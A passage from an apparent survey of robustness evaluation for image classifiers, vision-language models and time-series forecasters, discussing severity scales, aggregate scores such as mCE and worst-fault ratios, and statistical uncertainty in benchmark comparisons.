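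Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion set, ImageNet-P, made up of sequences of small changes. In one sequence, a photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The test measures how often a model changes its answer from one frame to the next. When the size of the picture changed gradually, ResNet-18, a standard classifier, changed its answer in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. A test with a few widely spaced levels could miss this instability.

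Speech researchers have long tested with street noise, wind and background chatter. A natural scale for these is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. At 10 decibels it has ten times the power, and at 0 decibels the two are equal, so a lower ratio means a more severe test. An engineer can measure this ratio in a moving car and look up the model's performance at that value, which isn't possible with a level from 1 to 5. But the ratio doesn't describe the type of noise, and a second person talking is likely to confuse a speech recogniser more than a steady hum of the same power.

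The noise scale $s$ in SensorFault-Bench can be converted to a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A standardised signal has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of $s^2$, so the ratio is $-20\log_{10}s$. That is 20 decibels at $s=0.1$, about 8 at 0.4 and 0 at 1. The upper half of the severity range, from 0.5 to 1, covers only the last six decibels, so evenly spaced severities would give a tester many measurements in very noisy conditions and few in mildly noisy ones.

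For tables of data, such as patient records, testers can make small changes to the values in each column (covariate). Scaling these changes by the column's standard deviation is convenient but can be unrealistic. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 units for blood pressure and 18 years for age. A change of 0.1 standard deviations is then 2 units of blood pressure, which is less than the error of many cuffs, and 1.8 years of age, an error that hardly ever occurs if the hospital has the date of birth. Each column's typical measurement error would be a better unit, in line with Scher and Trügler's argument that robustness depends on how accurate the instruments are.

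Some columns don't allow small changes. Moving a patient from ward 3 to ward 4, for example, is not a small change even though the numbers are close. SensorFault-Bench leaves a wind-direction code out of its noise and drift tests for this reason. Columns can also depend on each other, so changing a patient's weight but not their body mass index creates a record that no real patient could have.

### Requirements for a valid scale

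A disturbance must not change an input's right answer, or the test marks correct answers as wrong. With enough speckle in an image, nobody could tell what a road sign was, and a model's errors beyond that point no longer show a weakness.

Some disturbances change the right answer without hiding anything in the image. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly depend on the image, inverting the colours lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on average, and turning the image upside down lowered it by 10.3. They conclude that the models rely on normal colours and orientation. However, if a question asks for the colour of a car, inverting the colours changes the right answer, while the answer key stays the same. Some of the drop could therefore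 come from models that correctly described the altered image.

In tabular data, whether the correct answer stays the same can depend on what the change represents. Suppose a tester raises a recorded body temperature from 37.9 to 38.1 °C. If the change represents thermometer error, the patient is no sicker and the correct diagnosis stays the same, but if it represents a real rise in temperature, the patient may now have a fever.

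A severity scale's endpoints need a source because they determine what every severity in between means. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues list reported fault sizes for several of their scenarios. In aerospace studies, weak sensors recorded 0.3 to 0.7 times the true signal, close to the benchmark's lower limit of 0.25. The same literature describes constant offsets of 1.2% to 60% of a sensor's nominal value. They had reports of timing faults but no estimates of their size, so they chose those endpoints themselves. They describe $s=1$ only as the strongest condition tested, a weaker claim than the "maximum realistic intensity" of the 2025 framework.

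Even figures from good sources can be hard to convert into standard deviations. For a barometer that averages 1,000 hectopascals with a standard deviation of 10, the smallest reported offset, 1.2%, would be 12 hectopascals. That is 1.2 standard deviations, which exceeds the benchmark's maximum of 0.75. For a wind gauge that averages 10 metres per second with a standard deviation of 5, the same 1.2% is only 0.024 standard deviations, so a single maximum cannot be realistic for both instruments.

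Testers should also fix the scale before they see the results, since otherwise they could end it just below the severity at which a favoured model fails. *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations* (2026), which compares fourteen models for detecting anomalies in sensor data, set severity levels from each dataset's validation data and froze them before testing.

Finally, testers need to control randomness. Severity sets the typical size of the noise but not the individual draws, so one model may get luckier draws than another. Saxena and colleagues give each image a fixed random seed so that every model sees the same altered image. This makes the comparison fair, but other draws might have changed the result. SensorFault-Bench checks this by repeating the evaluation with four other seeds, each with 10,000 newly drawn test cases per dataset. The ratio of error under the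 most harmful fault to clean error moved by 0.004 to 0.037 on average, depending on the dataset, and by 0.106 at most. Chance could therefore explain a difference of 0.02 between two models, but not one of 0.5.

### Does higher severity make a harder test?

Higher severity usually makes a test harder, but there are many exceptions. VLM-RobustBench has 42 kinds of image change at three levels (low, middle and high), set so that the images look progressively worse, plus seven that are either on or off. On MMBench, low-level glass blur, which scatters and smooths nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points.

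The 1.6-point drop is hard to reconcile with the 4.0-point drop the paper reports for the three Qwen models under the same darkening. But JPEG compression shows the same contrast. The Qwen models dropped 0.3 points and the InternVL3.5 models 0.6 under high-level compression, compared with 7.0 and 9.8 under low-level glass blur.

These comparisons are between different kinds of change, whose levels never had a common unit. It is more surprising that glass blur, a single kind of change, did less harm at higher levels. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the high level. Eight of the nine models lost more at the low level than at the middle one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reversal is possibly because the published settings increase only the smoothing from level to level. If the pixels are scattered equally far each time, stronger smoothing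 may partly hide the damage.

Saxena and colleagues count how often such reversals occur. For each model and kind of change, they record a violation if the drop is larger at the low level than at the middle one, or larger at the middle level than at the high one. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that depend less on the image. They think the violations reflect real model behaviour because the seeds were fixed.

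These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Any reversal counts, even one caused by a single question, and the MMMU-Pro test had only 532 questions. Many changes also had almost no effect. At the low level, 276 of 378 results on MMMU-Pro were at most one point below the clean score. When three drops are all close to zero, their order is mostly luck, and a random order would violate the rule five times out of six. Fixed seeds make the result repeatable, but a different set of questions could give a different order. The larger effects mostly do grow with severity. Enlarging the image, the most harmful change on MMBench, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 2.3, 13.1 and 28.7 points at the three levels.

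Forecasting has a similar exception. When Windmann and colleagues tested a simple linear model, DLinear, on data from a water treatment plant, removing more readings sometimes improved its performance. They attribute this to repeating patterns in the data. Suppose a temperature follows the same cycle every 24 hours. Cutting out 12 hours joins midnight to noon and creates a sudden jump, but cutting out 24 hours joins midnight to midnight and creates almost no jump, so the larger gap is easier for the model to handle.

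The design of that test may also have contributed, because a gap also changes which stretch the model has to predict, and some stretches are easier than others. SensorFault-Bench avoids this by keeping the target fixed and filling the gap with the last valid value.

A tester who finds a reversal should therefore check the size of the effect, the number of test cases, and what the severity setting changes. The same checks apply to the reversal for the robot model in LIBERO-MOR.

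### Calibrating severity to people

The glass-blur results show that the person choosing the settings cannot reliably judge by eye how hard an image is for a model. A more careful way to use human vision would be to show altered photographs to volunteers and choose the settings at which they name 95%, 85% and 75% of the objects correctly. Level 2 fog and level 2 blur would then be equally hard for people. The measurements would also show whether the original label is still right, since an object that most volunteers can name is still recognisable.

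On a human scale, however, disturbances at the same level would not be equally hard for machines. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, who compared people with neural networks on noisy and distorted images and found that the two make different kinds of mistakes. They also cite Dodge and Karam, who found that people cope better than networks with noise and blur, even after the networks are trained further on such images. A human scale is most useful for questions about replacing or assisting people, such as whether a model can still read road signs in fog that a driver can see through.

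Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for the difficulty of each corruption. They divide a model's errors under that corruption by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier. By this measure, all corruptions are equally hard for AlexNet, but not for newer models. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under brightness changes and 89% as many under glass blur.

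### Equal severity on different scales

If two disturbances both have a severity of 0.4, each is 40% of the way from no effect to the strongest setting the testers chose for it. The two may still differ in how common, physically large or harmful they are.

At the same severity, the physical size of a fault can differ even between sensors of the same type. Readings from an outdoor thermometer might have a standard deviation of 10 °C, and those from one in a wine cellar 0.5 °C. Drift at $s=0.4$ then adds 3 °C to the first and 0.15 °C to the second, even if the instruments are identical and equally worn. This is because standardising scales the fault by how much the temperature varies, not by how badly the thermometer works.

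The harm a fault does also depends on the model. For the thermometer with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the table compares two simple forecasters, one that repeats the last reading and one that forecasts the average of the last 24. It gives the expected increase in each forecaster's MSE at $s=0.4$, assuming that their errors on clean data average zero.

| Fault at $s=0.4$ | Repeats the last reading | Averages the last 24 readings |
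|---|---|---|
| Drift (+1.5 °C throughout) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Noise (2 °C) | 4.00 | 0.17 |
| Spike (+15 °C once) | 2.37 | 0.10 |

Noise is the worst disturbance for the first forecaster, but drift is by far the worst for the second. Averaging smooths out noise and dilutes a spike, but it doesn't reduce an offset that all the readings share. Drift and spikes have similar values in the first column, but drift makes every forecast 1.5 °C too high, while the spike makes one forecast in 95 wrong by 15 °C and doesn't affect the others.

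Tests on real models also show such changes of order. In VLM-RobustBench, the Gemma model lost 12.9 points to high-level shot noise and 10.1 to solarising, which inverts the brighter parts of an image. The Qwen models lost more to solarising (9.0 points) than to shot noise (5.1). No adjustment of the severity scales could therefore make equal levels of the two disturbances equally hard for both Gemma and Qwen.

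Severities therefore work best for comparing models under the same disturbance. To compare different disturbances, an operator needs to know how often and how strongly each occurs in their own system. If the thermometers in a factory have never drifted by more than 2 °C, the operator can set $s=1$ to 2 °C and do the same for the other faults. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues make the endpoints adjustable for this purpose, but the results then apply to that factory and can no longer be compared with the standard benchmark scores.

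## How are results across severities turned into a robustness score?

ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates for every model, one for each of fifteen corruptions at each of five severity levels. To rank models, testers combine such results into a single number. They choose how much weight to give each severity and disturbance, and whether to compare a model with its own performance on undisturbed inputs. These choices can change the models' ranking.

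### Corruption error on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich start from $E_{s,c}^{f}$, the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at level $s$. They add up the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, which gives the corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the fifteen corruptions. A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, though its average error rate on the corrupted images is about 61%, calculated from the published figures.

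Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes a mistake count more under corruptions that AlexNet handled well. AlexNet got 56.5% of images wrong under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. Cutting a model's error rate by one percentage point therefore lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even an imaginary model that is always wrong. That baseline would make every mistake count equally.

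A model that makes few errors on clean images usually gets a good mCE too, even if corruption hurts it badly. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each model's clean error at every level:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rises by 45.1 points, from 43.5% to an average of 88.6%. ResNet-50's rises by 47.0 points, from 23.9% to about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 70.9/88.6, or 80%, which means it makes a fifth fewer mistakes in the noise than AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is 47.0/45.1, or 104%, which means the noise raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's.

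The two averages can also rank models differently. ResNet-50 has a better mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7% against 84.7%) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0% against 103.9%). The rankings differ more strongly for the three road-sign models in this table, which uses model B instead of AlexNet as the baseline.

| Model | Clean error | Average error under noise | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
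|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| B | 10% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 30% | 32% | 63% | 5% |

A ranks first by corruption error and C ranks first by relative corruption error, although A is more accurate than C at every noise level. A model that always answers "stop sign" would have a relative corruption error of zero, because its error is the same with and without corruption. Relative corruption error accounts for clean error by subtracting it, while effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy expected from its performance on clean data.

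The relative score also becomes unstable when a corruption barely affects the baseline. JPEG compression raised the error of AlexNet, the baseline, by only 17 points and that of SqueezeNet, a small network, by about 39 points, which gives SqueezeNet a relative corruption error of 229%. Including JPEG compression raises SqueezeNet's relative mCE from about 110% to 118%.

### Relative performance of a forecaster

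In their 2025 framework for forecasting, Windmann and colleagues compare each model only with itself. For a single test case $(X,Y)$, they divide the loss on clean data by the loss on disturbed data:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,d,s,X,Y)=\frac{\mu(f(X),Y)+\varepsilon}{\mu\big(f(X_d^{(s)}),Y_d^{(s)}\big)+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A relative performance of 1 means the disturbance had no effect, and 0.5 means it doubled the error. The value can exceed 1 because a model sometimes forecasts better from disturbed readings.

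The score for one disturbance averages this ratio over all severities from 0 to 1 and over all test cases:

$$R_d(f,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\mu_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,d,s,\mathcal{X},\mathcal{Y})\,ds\right]$$

Suppose a model's error grows linearly with severity and has doubled by $s=1$. Its relative performance at severity $s$ is $1/(1+s)$, so its score is the integral of this from 0 to 1, which is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A second model, whose error is unchanged up to $s=0.5$ and then doubles at once, scores $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$. Both have a relative performance of 0.5 at full severity, so a test at that severity alone would not distinguish them. The score doesn't show where the decline begins, since a model with a relative performance of 0.75 at every severity would also score 0.75.

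### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

The 2025 score takes a ratio for each test case and then averages the ratios. Averaging the errors first and then taking a single ratio can give a very different result. Suppose a test has two cases with clean errors of 0.01 and 1.00, and a fault adds 0.10 to both.

| | Clean error | Error with fault | Clean ÷ fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
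| Hard case | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.605 | 0.50 or 0.83 |

The average of the two ratios is 0.50, which suggests that the fault roughly doubles the error. The ratio of the two averages is about 0.83, which suggests that the error rises by a fifth. Averaging the ratios counts both cases equally, so the elevenfold rise in the easy case lowers the score a lot. The ratio of averages depends mostly on the hard case, because its errors are much larger. If an error of 0.11 is still too small to matter to the operator, 0.83 is the more useful figure.

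Averaging the ratios can also make a harmful fault look helpful, because a case's ratio can't fall below zero but can rise almost without limit if a disturbed forecast happens to land close to the truth. For example, ten cases might each have a clean error of 1.00, and a fault might double the error in nine of them but by luck reduce it to 0.10 in the tenth. The average error rises from 1.00 to 1.81, and the ratio of averages is 0.55. But the individual ratios are 0.5 nine times and 10 once, which average 1.45, so the model seems to benefit from the fault.

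### Combining the disturbances

To get an overall score, the 2025 framework multiplies the scores for the separate disturbances:

$$R(f,\mu)=\prod_{d\in\mathcal{D}}R_d(f,\mu)$$

Windmann and colleagues considered two alternatives to multiplying the scores. They thought that averaging could understate a complete failure under one disturbance, and that taking the lowest score could miss gradual losses under the others. A product is sensitive to both complete failures and gradual losses.

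Multiplying the scores also makes small losses look large. A model that scores 0.95 on each of ten disturbances gets $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. The most robust of the nine models in the 2025 study, a recurrent network called an LSTM, scored 0.64 on average, which would be about 0.96 per disturbance if all ten scores were equal. The result also depends on the number of disturbances, since twenty scores of 0.95 would give 0.36. Two of the framework's ten disturbances only affect sensors with a few fixed states. On a dataset without such sensors, at most eight can lower the score, and eight scores of 0.95 give 0.66.

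The next table compares the three rules on invented models with four disturbances.

| Model | Drift | Noise | Gap | Stuck sensor | Mean | Product | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | **0.88** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 | **0.55** | 0.75 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | **0.80** |

A different model ranks first under each rule. D is unaffected by anything except a stuck sensor, so it is the most robust of the three for an operator whose sensors never stick. It ranks last under the worst-case rule only because of its stuck-sensor result. If nobody knows which faults will occur, or if a single failure would have very serious consequences, F or E is the safer choice.

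The mean and the product also depend on how finely the testers divide up the faults. A filled gap looks much like a stuck sensor, so a model that handles constant readings badly loses points twice. Adding another similar fault would lower the model's mean and product further but would barely change its worst score.

### The 2026 replacement

SensorFault-Bench changes each of these steps. For every fault $p$, Windmann and colleagues first average the squared errors over test cases and severities, and only then take a ratio:

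$$\mathcal{D}_p(f)=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_p(f)}{\mathrm{MSE}_c(f)}$$

$\mathrm{MSE}_p$ is the average error under the fault, and $\mathrm{MSE}_c$ is the average error on clean data. This ratio divides the fault error by the clean error, the reverse of the 2025 ratio, so higher is worse, and 2 means that the fault doubles the error. In the two-case example, it is 0.605/0.505, or 1.20.

The overall score is the model's ratio under its most harmful fault, the worst-scenario degradation:

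$$\mathcal{D}_w(f)=\max_{p}\ \mathcal{D}_p(f)$$

$\mathcal{D}_w$ is the maximum across faults, but each fault's value is an average over mild and strong cases, so $\mathcal{D}_w$ doesn't measure the damage at the worst severity. If a model's error grows steadily with severity and has doubled by $s=1$, its ratio for that fault is 1.5, not 2.

The ratio $\mathcal{D}_w$ doesn't measure the size of the errors, so the benchmark also reports the clean error $\mathrm{MSE}_c$ and the fault-time error $\mathrm{MSE}_w$, which is the average error under the model's most harmful fault. The three are related by $\mathrm{MSE}_w=\mathcal{D}_w\times\mathrm{MSE}_c$. Two models tested on the road-traffic data show why all three are useful.

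| Model | Clean error | Worst ratio | Fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (a transformer network) | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| SeasonalNaive (repeats the previous day) | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |

SeasonalNaive looks much more robust than PatchTST by the ratio, but its error under its worst fault is twice PatchTST's. SeasonalNaive's clean error is so large that the fault adds relatively little to it.

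Different models can have different worst faults, so $\mathrm{MSE}_w$ doesn't compare them under the same conditions. On air-quality data from Beijing, the worst fault was a weakened signal for GRU, a recurrent network, and noise for ModernTCN. Someone who expects a particular fault should compare the models' errors under that fault.

### How often does each severity occur?

The road-sign models' averages changed when mild noise became more common, and these scores can change for the same reason. SensorFault-Bench draws each test case's severity uniformly between 0 and 1, so faults between 0.9 and 1.0 count as much as faults between 0 and 0.1. ImageNet-C makes a similar assumption by giving its five severity levels equal weight.

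The effect is easy to calculate for the two thermometer forecasters from the previous section. The thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 5 °C, so noise of severity $s$ has a typical size of $5s$ degrees. This noise adds $25s^2$ to the MSE of the forecaster that repeats the last reading, and $25s^2/24$ to the MSE of the one that averages the last 24 readings. Suppose their clean MSEs are 5 and 12, respectively.

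If all severities are equally likely, the average of $s^2$ is $1/3$. Suppose instead that mild faults are more common, with a probability density of $2(1-s)$, which falls steadily to zero at $s=1$. The average severity drops from $1/2$ to $1/3$, and the average of $s^2$ becomes

$$\int_0^1 2(1-s)\,s^2\,ds=\frac{2}{3}-\frac{2}{4}=\frac{1}{6}$$

| Average MSE | Repeats the last reading | Averages the last 24 readings |
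|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Noise, all severities equally likely | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Noise, mild severities more likely | 9.2 | 12.2 |

The averaging forecaster has the lower error under noise when all severities are weighted equally, but the other does when mild noise gets more weight. The forecasters and their degradation curves are the same under both weightings.

Windmann and colleagues applied the same reweighting to the real models in SensorFault-Bench. The model with the lowest worst ratio stayed the same on all four datasets, but the model with the lowest fault-time error changed on two. On the traffic data, ModernTCN had a lower error than PatchTST before the reweighting (0.728 against 0.759), but PatchTST had the lower error afterward (0.624 against 0.666). PatchTST is more accurate on clean data but degrades more under strong faults, so giving those faults less weight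 favors it. On the wind-turbine data, ModernTCN replaced GRU as the model with the lowest error, but the difference was only about 0.001, too small to matter.

Both weightings leave out the hours when nothing is wrong. If noise is present for a share $q$ of the time, with all severities equally likely, the first thermometer forecaster has an average MSE of $5+8.33q$ and the second has an average MSE of $12+0.35q$. The second is the better choice only if the thermometer is noisy more than about 88% of the time. Windmann and colleagues say that neither weighting estimates how often each severity occurs in use, and that an operator with fault records can replace the weighting with a distribution based on those records.

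### Changes of answer that accuracy misses

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs right at one noise level and 80 at the next. They may be the same 80, or the model may now get 15 of those wrong and 15 others right. Accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case at least 30 answers have changed.

The frame sequences of ImageNet-P measure such changes directly. If a model changes its answer $k_i$ times in sequence $i$, and there are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, Hendrycks and Dietterich define its flip probability as

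$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs of consecutive frames. Noisy frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame.

ResNet-18's flip probability when the picture's size changes is 15.6%, which would mean its answer changes four or five times in 30 steps. AlexNet's is 23.5%. Dividing ResNet-18's flip probability by AlexNet's gives ResNet-18's flip rate, 66%. The mean flip rate is the average flip rate over ten kinds of perturbation. A related measure tracks how much the model's five most likely answers change rank.

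Testers can compute the flip rate on unlabelled photographs because the formula doesn't use the correct answer. But a model that gives the same answer to every image has a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate is only meaningful alongside accuracy. Flip rate and mean corruption error (mCE) can also rank models differently. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

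### Changes in the model's answer probabilities

A model's confidence can change even when its answer stays the same. To measure this, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test set called Bench-C. It has 849 multiple-choice questions about images, which become 80,655 altered cases when nineteen corruptions are each applied at five severity levels. They tested thirteen models and recorded the probability each one gave to every answer option.

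Their score, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), starts from the gap between confidence and correctness. If the model's top answer is right, the gap is 1 minus the probability of that answer. If the top answer is wrong, the gap is the probability itself. $\Delta\mathcal{C}$ is the change in this gap from the clean image to the corrupted one. $\Delta\mathcal{S}$ is the change in how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the options, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $[x]_+$ standing for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the score is

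$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta\mathcal{C}-[\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+-[\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+$$

A negative score means the probabilities have become less reliable. The middle term penalizes a gap that widens while the model becomes more decisive. The last term reduces the credit for a gap that narrows while the model becomes less decisive.

Suppose a model gives the right option 70% on the clean image and 40% on the corrupted one, where it is still the top answer. Accuracy doesn't change, but the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.60 and the RAS is −0.30. In another case, the first of four options is right, and the model's probabilities go from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 10, 80, 5 and 5%. The model has gone from a hesitant right answer to a confident wrong one. The gap grows from 0.60 to 0.80, the penalty is about 0.08, and the RAS is −0.28. The score is therefore slightly worse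 for a drop in confidence that changed no answer than for the loss of a right answer. Few users would agree with that ranking, so RAS should be reported together with accuracy.

Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can raise a model's accuracy while making its answer probabilities less reliable overall. Accuracy can rise because corruption also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Across all models and conditions, 12.0% of cases went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Corruption corrected 10% of the answers that were wrong on the clean image and made 23% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a model with a clean accuracy below about 30% would improve, because it has many wrong answers to correct and few right ones to lose.

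All thirteen models started above that, at 35% to 67%. Each lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points of accuracy when averaged over all corruptions and levels, so corruption improves accuracy only in particular conditions. The hidden loss of confidence was also small. In the 40% of cases where the model was right both times, the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by about two percentage points on average.

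For ranking models, RAS adds little to the change in accuracy, since no model's position differs by more than two places between the two. The RAS ranking differs far more from a ranking by accuracy on the corrupted images, where Qwen2.5-VL comes first with 55%. It comes last on RAS because it also had the highest clean accuracy and lost the most. The frequencies in Bench-C don't apply to ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues kept only questions on which three small models changed their answers as the severity changed. They therefore describe the set as a diagnostic tool, not an estimate of how often models fail.

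### How certain is a score?

Part of any difference between two scores is due to chance, including the random draw of severities and faults. When Windmann and colleagues repeated the SensorFault-Bench evaluation with new draws, one repeat changed which fault was most harmful for three of the seven models on the Beijing data. Taking the worst of several estimates also pushes the score up, because the highest estimate is often one that chance has raised. If four faults all have a true ratio of 1.20 and each estimate is typically off by 0.02, the largest of the four estimates will be about 1.22 on average.

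Testing both models on the same cases makes a comparison much less subject to chance. Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right and another gets 880. If each model saw a separate set of photographs, the typical chance error in the difference is 1.4 percentage points, so the 2-point lead could easily be luck. Suppose instead that they saw the same photographs, and that both were right on 870, both were wrong on 90, the first alone was right on 30, and the second alone was right on 10. The comparison then depends only on the 40 photographs where they differ, and the typical chance error shrinks to about 0.6 points, less than a third of the lead.

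The bootstrap estimates chance error when no simple formula is available, as with a maximum of ratios. The computer draws 10,000 cases at random, with replacement, from a test set of 10,000, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the score on this new set, then repeats both steps many times. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores.

For GRU on the wind-turbine data, the interval for the fault-time error runs from 0.357 to 0.378, a width of about 6% of the error. The interval for the worst ratio runs from 1.056 to 1.072, a width of 1.5% of the ratio. The ratio is steadier because SensorFault-Bench uses the same test cases for the clean and the disturbed error. If a resampled set contains many difficult cases, both errors rise and the ratio hardly changes.

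Two models may differ even when their intervals overlap. On the Beijing data, GRU's clean error was 0.281 (0.263 to 0.301) and ModernTCN's was 0.301 (0.282 to 0.322). Both models were tested on the same cases, so the way to compare them is to resample those cases and compute an interval for the difference in their errors.

A bootstrap interval only covers chance variation in what is resampled. SensorFault-Bench resamples test cases but keeps the trained models fixed. The cases are also far from independent. For the electricity transformer, the benchmark draws 10,000 cases from a test period with only about 3,400 different windows, most of which overlap heavily with their neighbours. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about how the model would do in another year.

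Randomness in training adds more variation. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and the search for settings with three random seeds. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the worst ratio varied by at most 0.118 between seeds. GRU's bootstrap interval on the transformer data is only 0.010 wide, so a lead well outside such an interval could still disappear after retraining. The leading models on each dataset were the same with all three seeds, but some smaller effects changed. For example, training on simulated faults made models more robust on the Beijing and wind-turbine data with some seeds and less robust with others.

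The same problem occurs with images. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty ResNet-50 classifiers with the same procedure, and the classifiers' accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a researcher who trained each of two methods once could easily mistake luck for an improvement of that size.

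The 2025 forecasting study, which used one fixed seed for all its training runs, reports a mean robustness score of 0.64 for the LSTM and 0.59 for the GRU across six datasets, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.35. The scores vary widely between datasets, and these figures don't establish which model is more robust. They are compatible with the LSTM leading by about 0.05 on every dataset, which would be fairly convincing, but also with it leading by a wide margin on three datasets and trailing on the other three, which would not.

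## How can robustness be told apart from inherent performance?

A model's accuracy on disturbed data depends on its accuracy without the disturbance and on how much of that accuracy it keeps, and a high score can come from either. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models, called G and H here. On the standard test set, G classifies 80% of the images correctly and H 90%. On a second test set with a shifted distribution, G classifies 75% correctly and H 76%.

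H is the better model to deploy under this shift, by one point, and it is also better if only some inputs are shifted. If the share of shifted inputs is $q$, G's accuracy is $80-5q$ percent and H's is $90-14q$ percent, so H's lead shrinks from ten points to one as $q$ rises from 0 to 1. G is still the more robust model, because it loses five points where H loses fourteen. This matters when conditions are worse than those in the test. If a harsher shift increased both losses by a quarter, G would be ahead, with 73.75% against 72.5%.

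Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder because models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more accurate on shifted data, whether or not they are robust. Someone who ranks models by shifted accuracy can therefore mistake a generally better model for a more robust one. Taori and colleagues found that this confounding explained many of the robustness gains that earlier researchers had reported.

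### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared image classifiers in 2019 and concluded that robustness "in itself has barely changed" since AlexNet (2012), with better accuracy on clean images explaining most of the improvement on corrupted ones. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50 (2015), the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the mCE, which measures errors on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's, fell from 100% to 76.7%. But many of the later networks had a worse relative mCE than AlexNet, meaning that corruption raised their error rates by more.

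How far this conclusion holds depends on how we adjust for clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues list both networks' average accuracy over 38 sets of corrupted images. AlexNet falls from 56.5% on clean images to 21.6% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to 41.6%. The table compares the two falls in four ways. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | More robust |
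|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 35.0 points | 34.5 points | Nearly tied |
| Share of accuracy kept | 38% | 55% | ResNet-50 |
| Error multiplied by | 1.8 | 2.4 | AlexNet |
| Odds divided by | 4.7 | 4.5 | Nearly tied |

The finding also describes a particular period. PNASNet-5, a later network in the same list, falls only 21 points, from 82.7% to 61.8%.

### Effective and relative robustness

All four measures in the table rely on an assumed rule for how much accuracy a model should lose. Taori and colleagues instead estimated the expected loss by testing 78 ImageNet classifiers without special robustness training on the standard test set and several shifted ones. One of the shifted sets was ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. Every classifier did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original, but clean accuracy predicted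 accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A line fitted to these results therefore gives the ImageNetV2 accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given clean accuracy.

Before fitting the line, they convert each accuracy $x$ to the logarithm of its odds, $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This scale spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%, where one point is a large change (going from 98% to 99% halves the errors). Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the fitted baseline as

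$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big)$$

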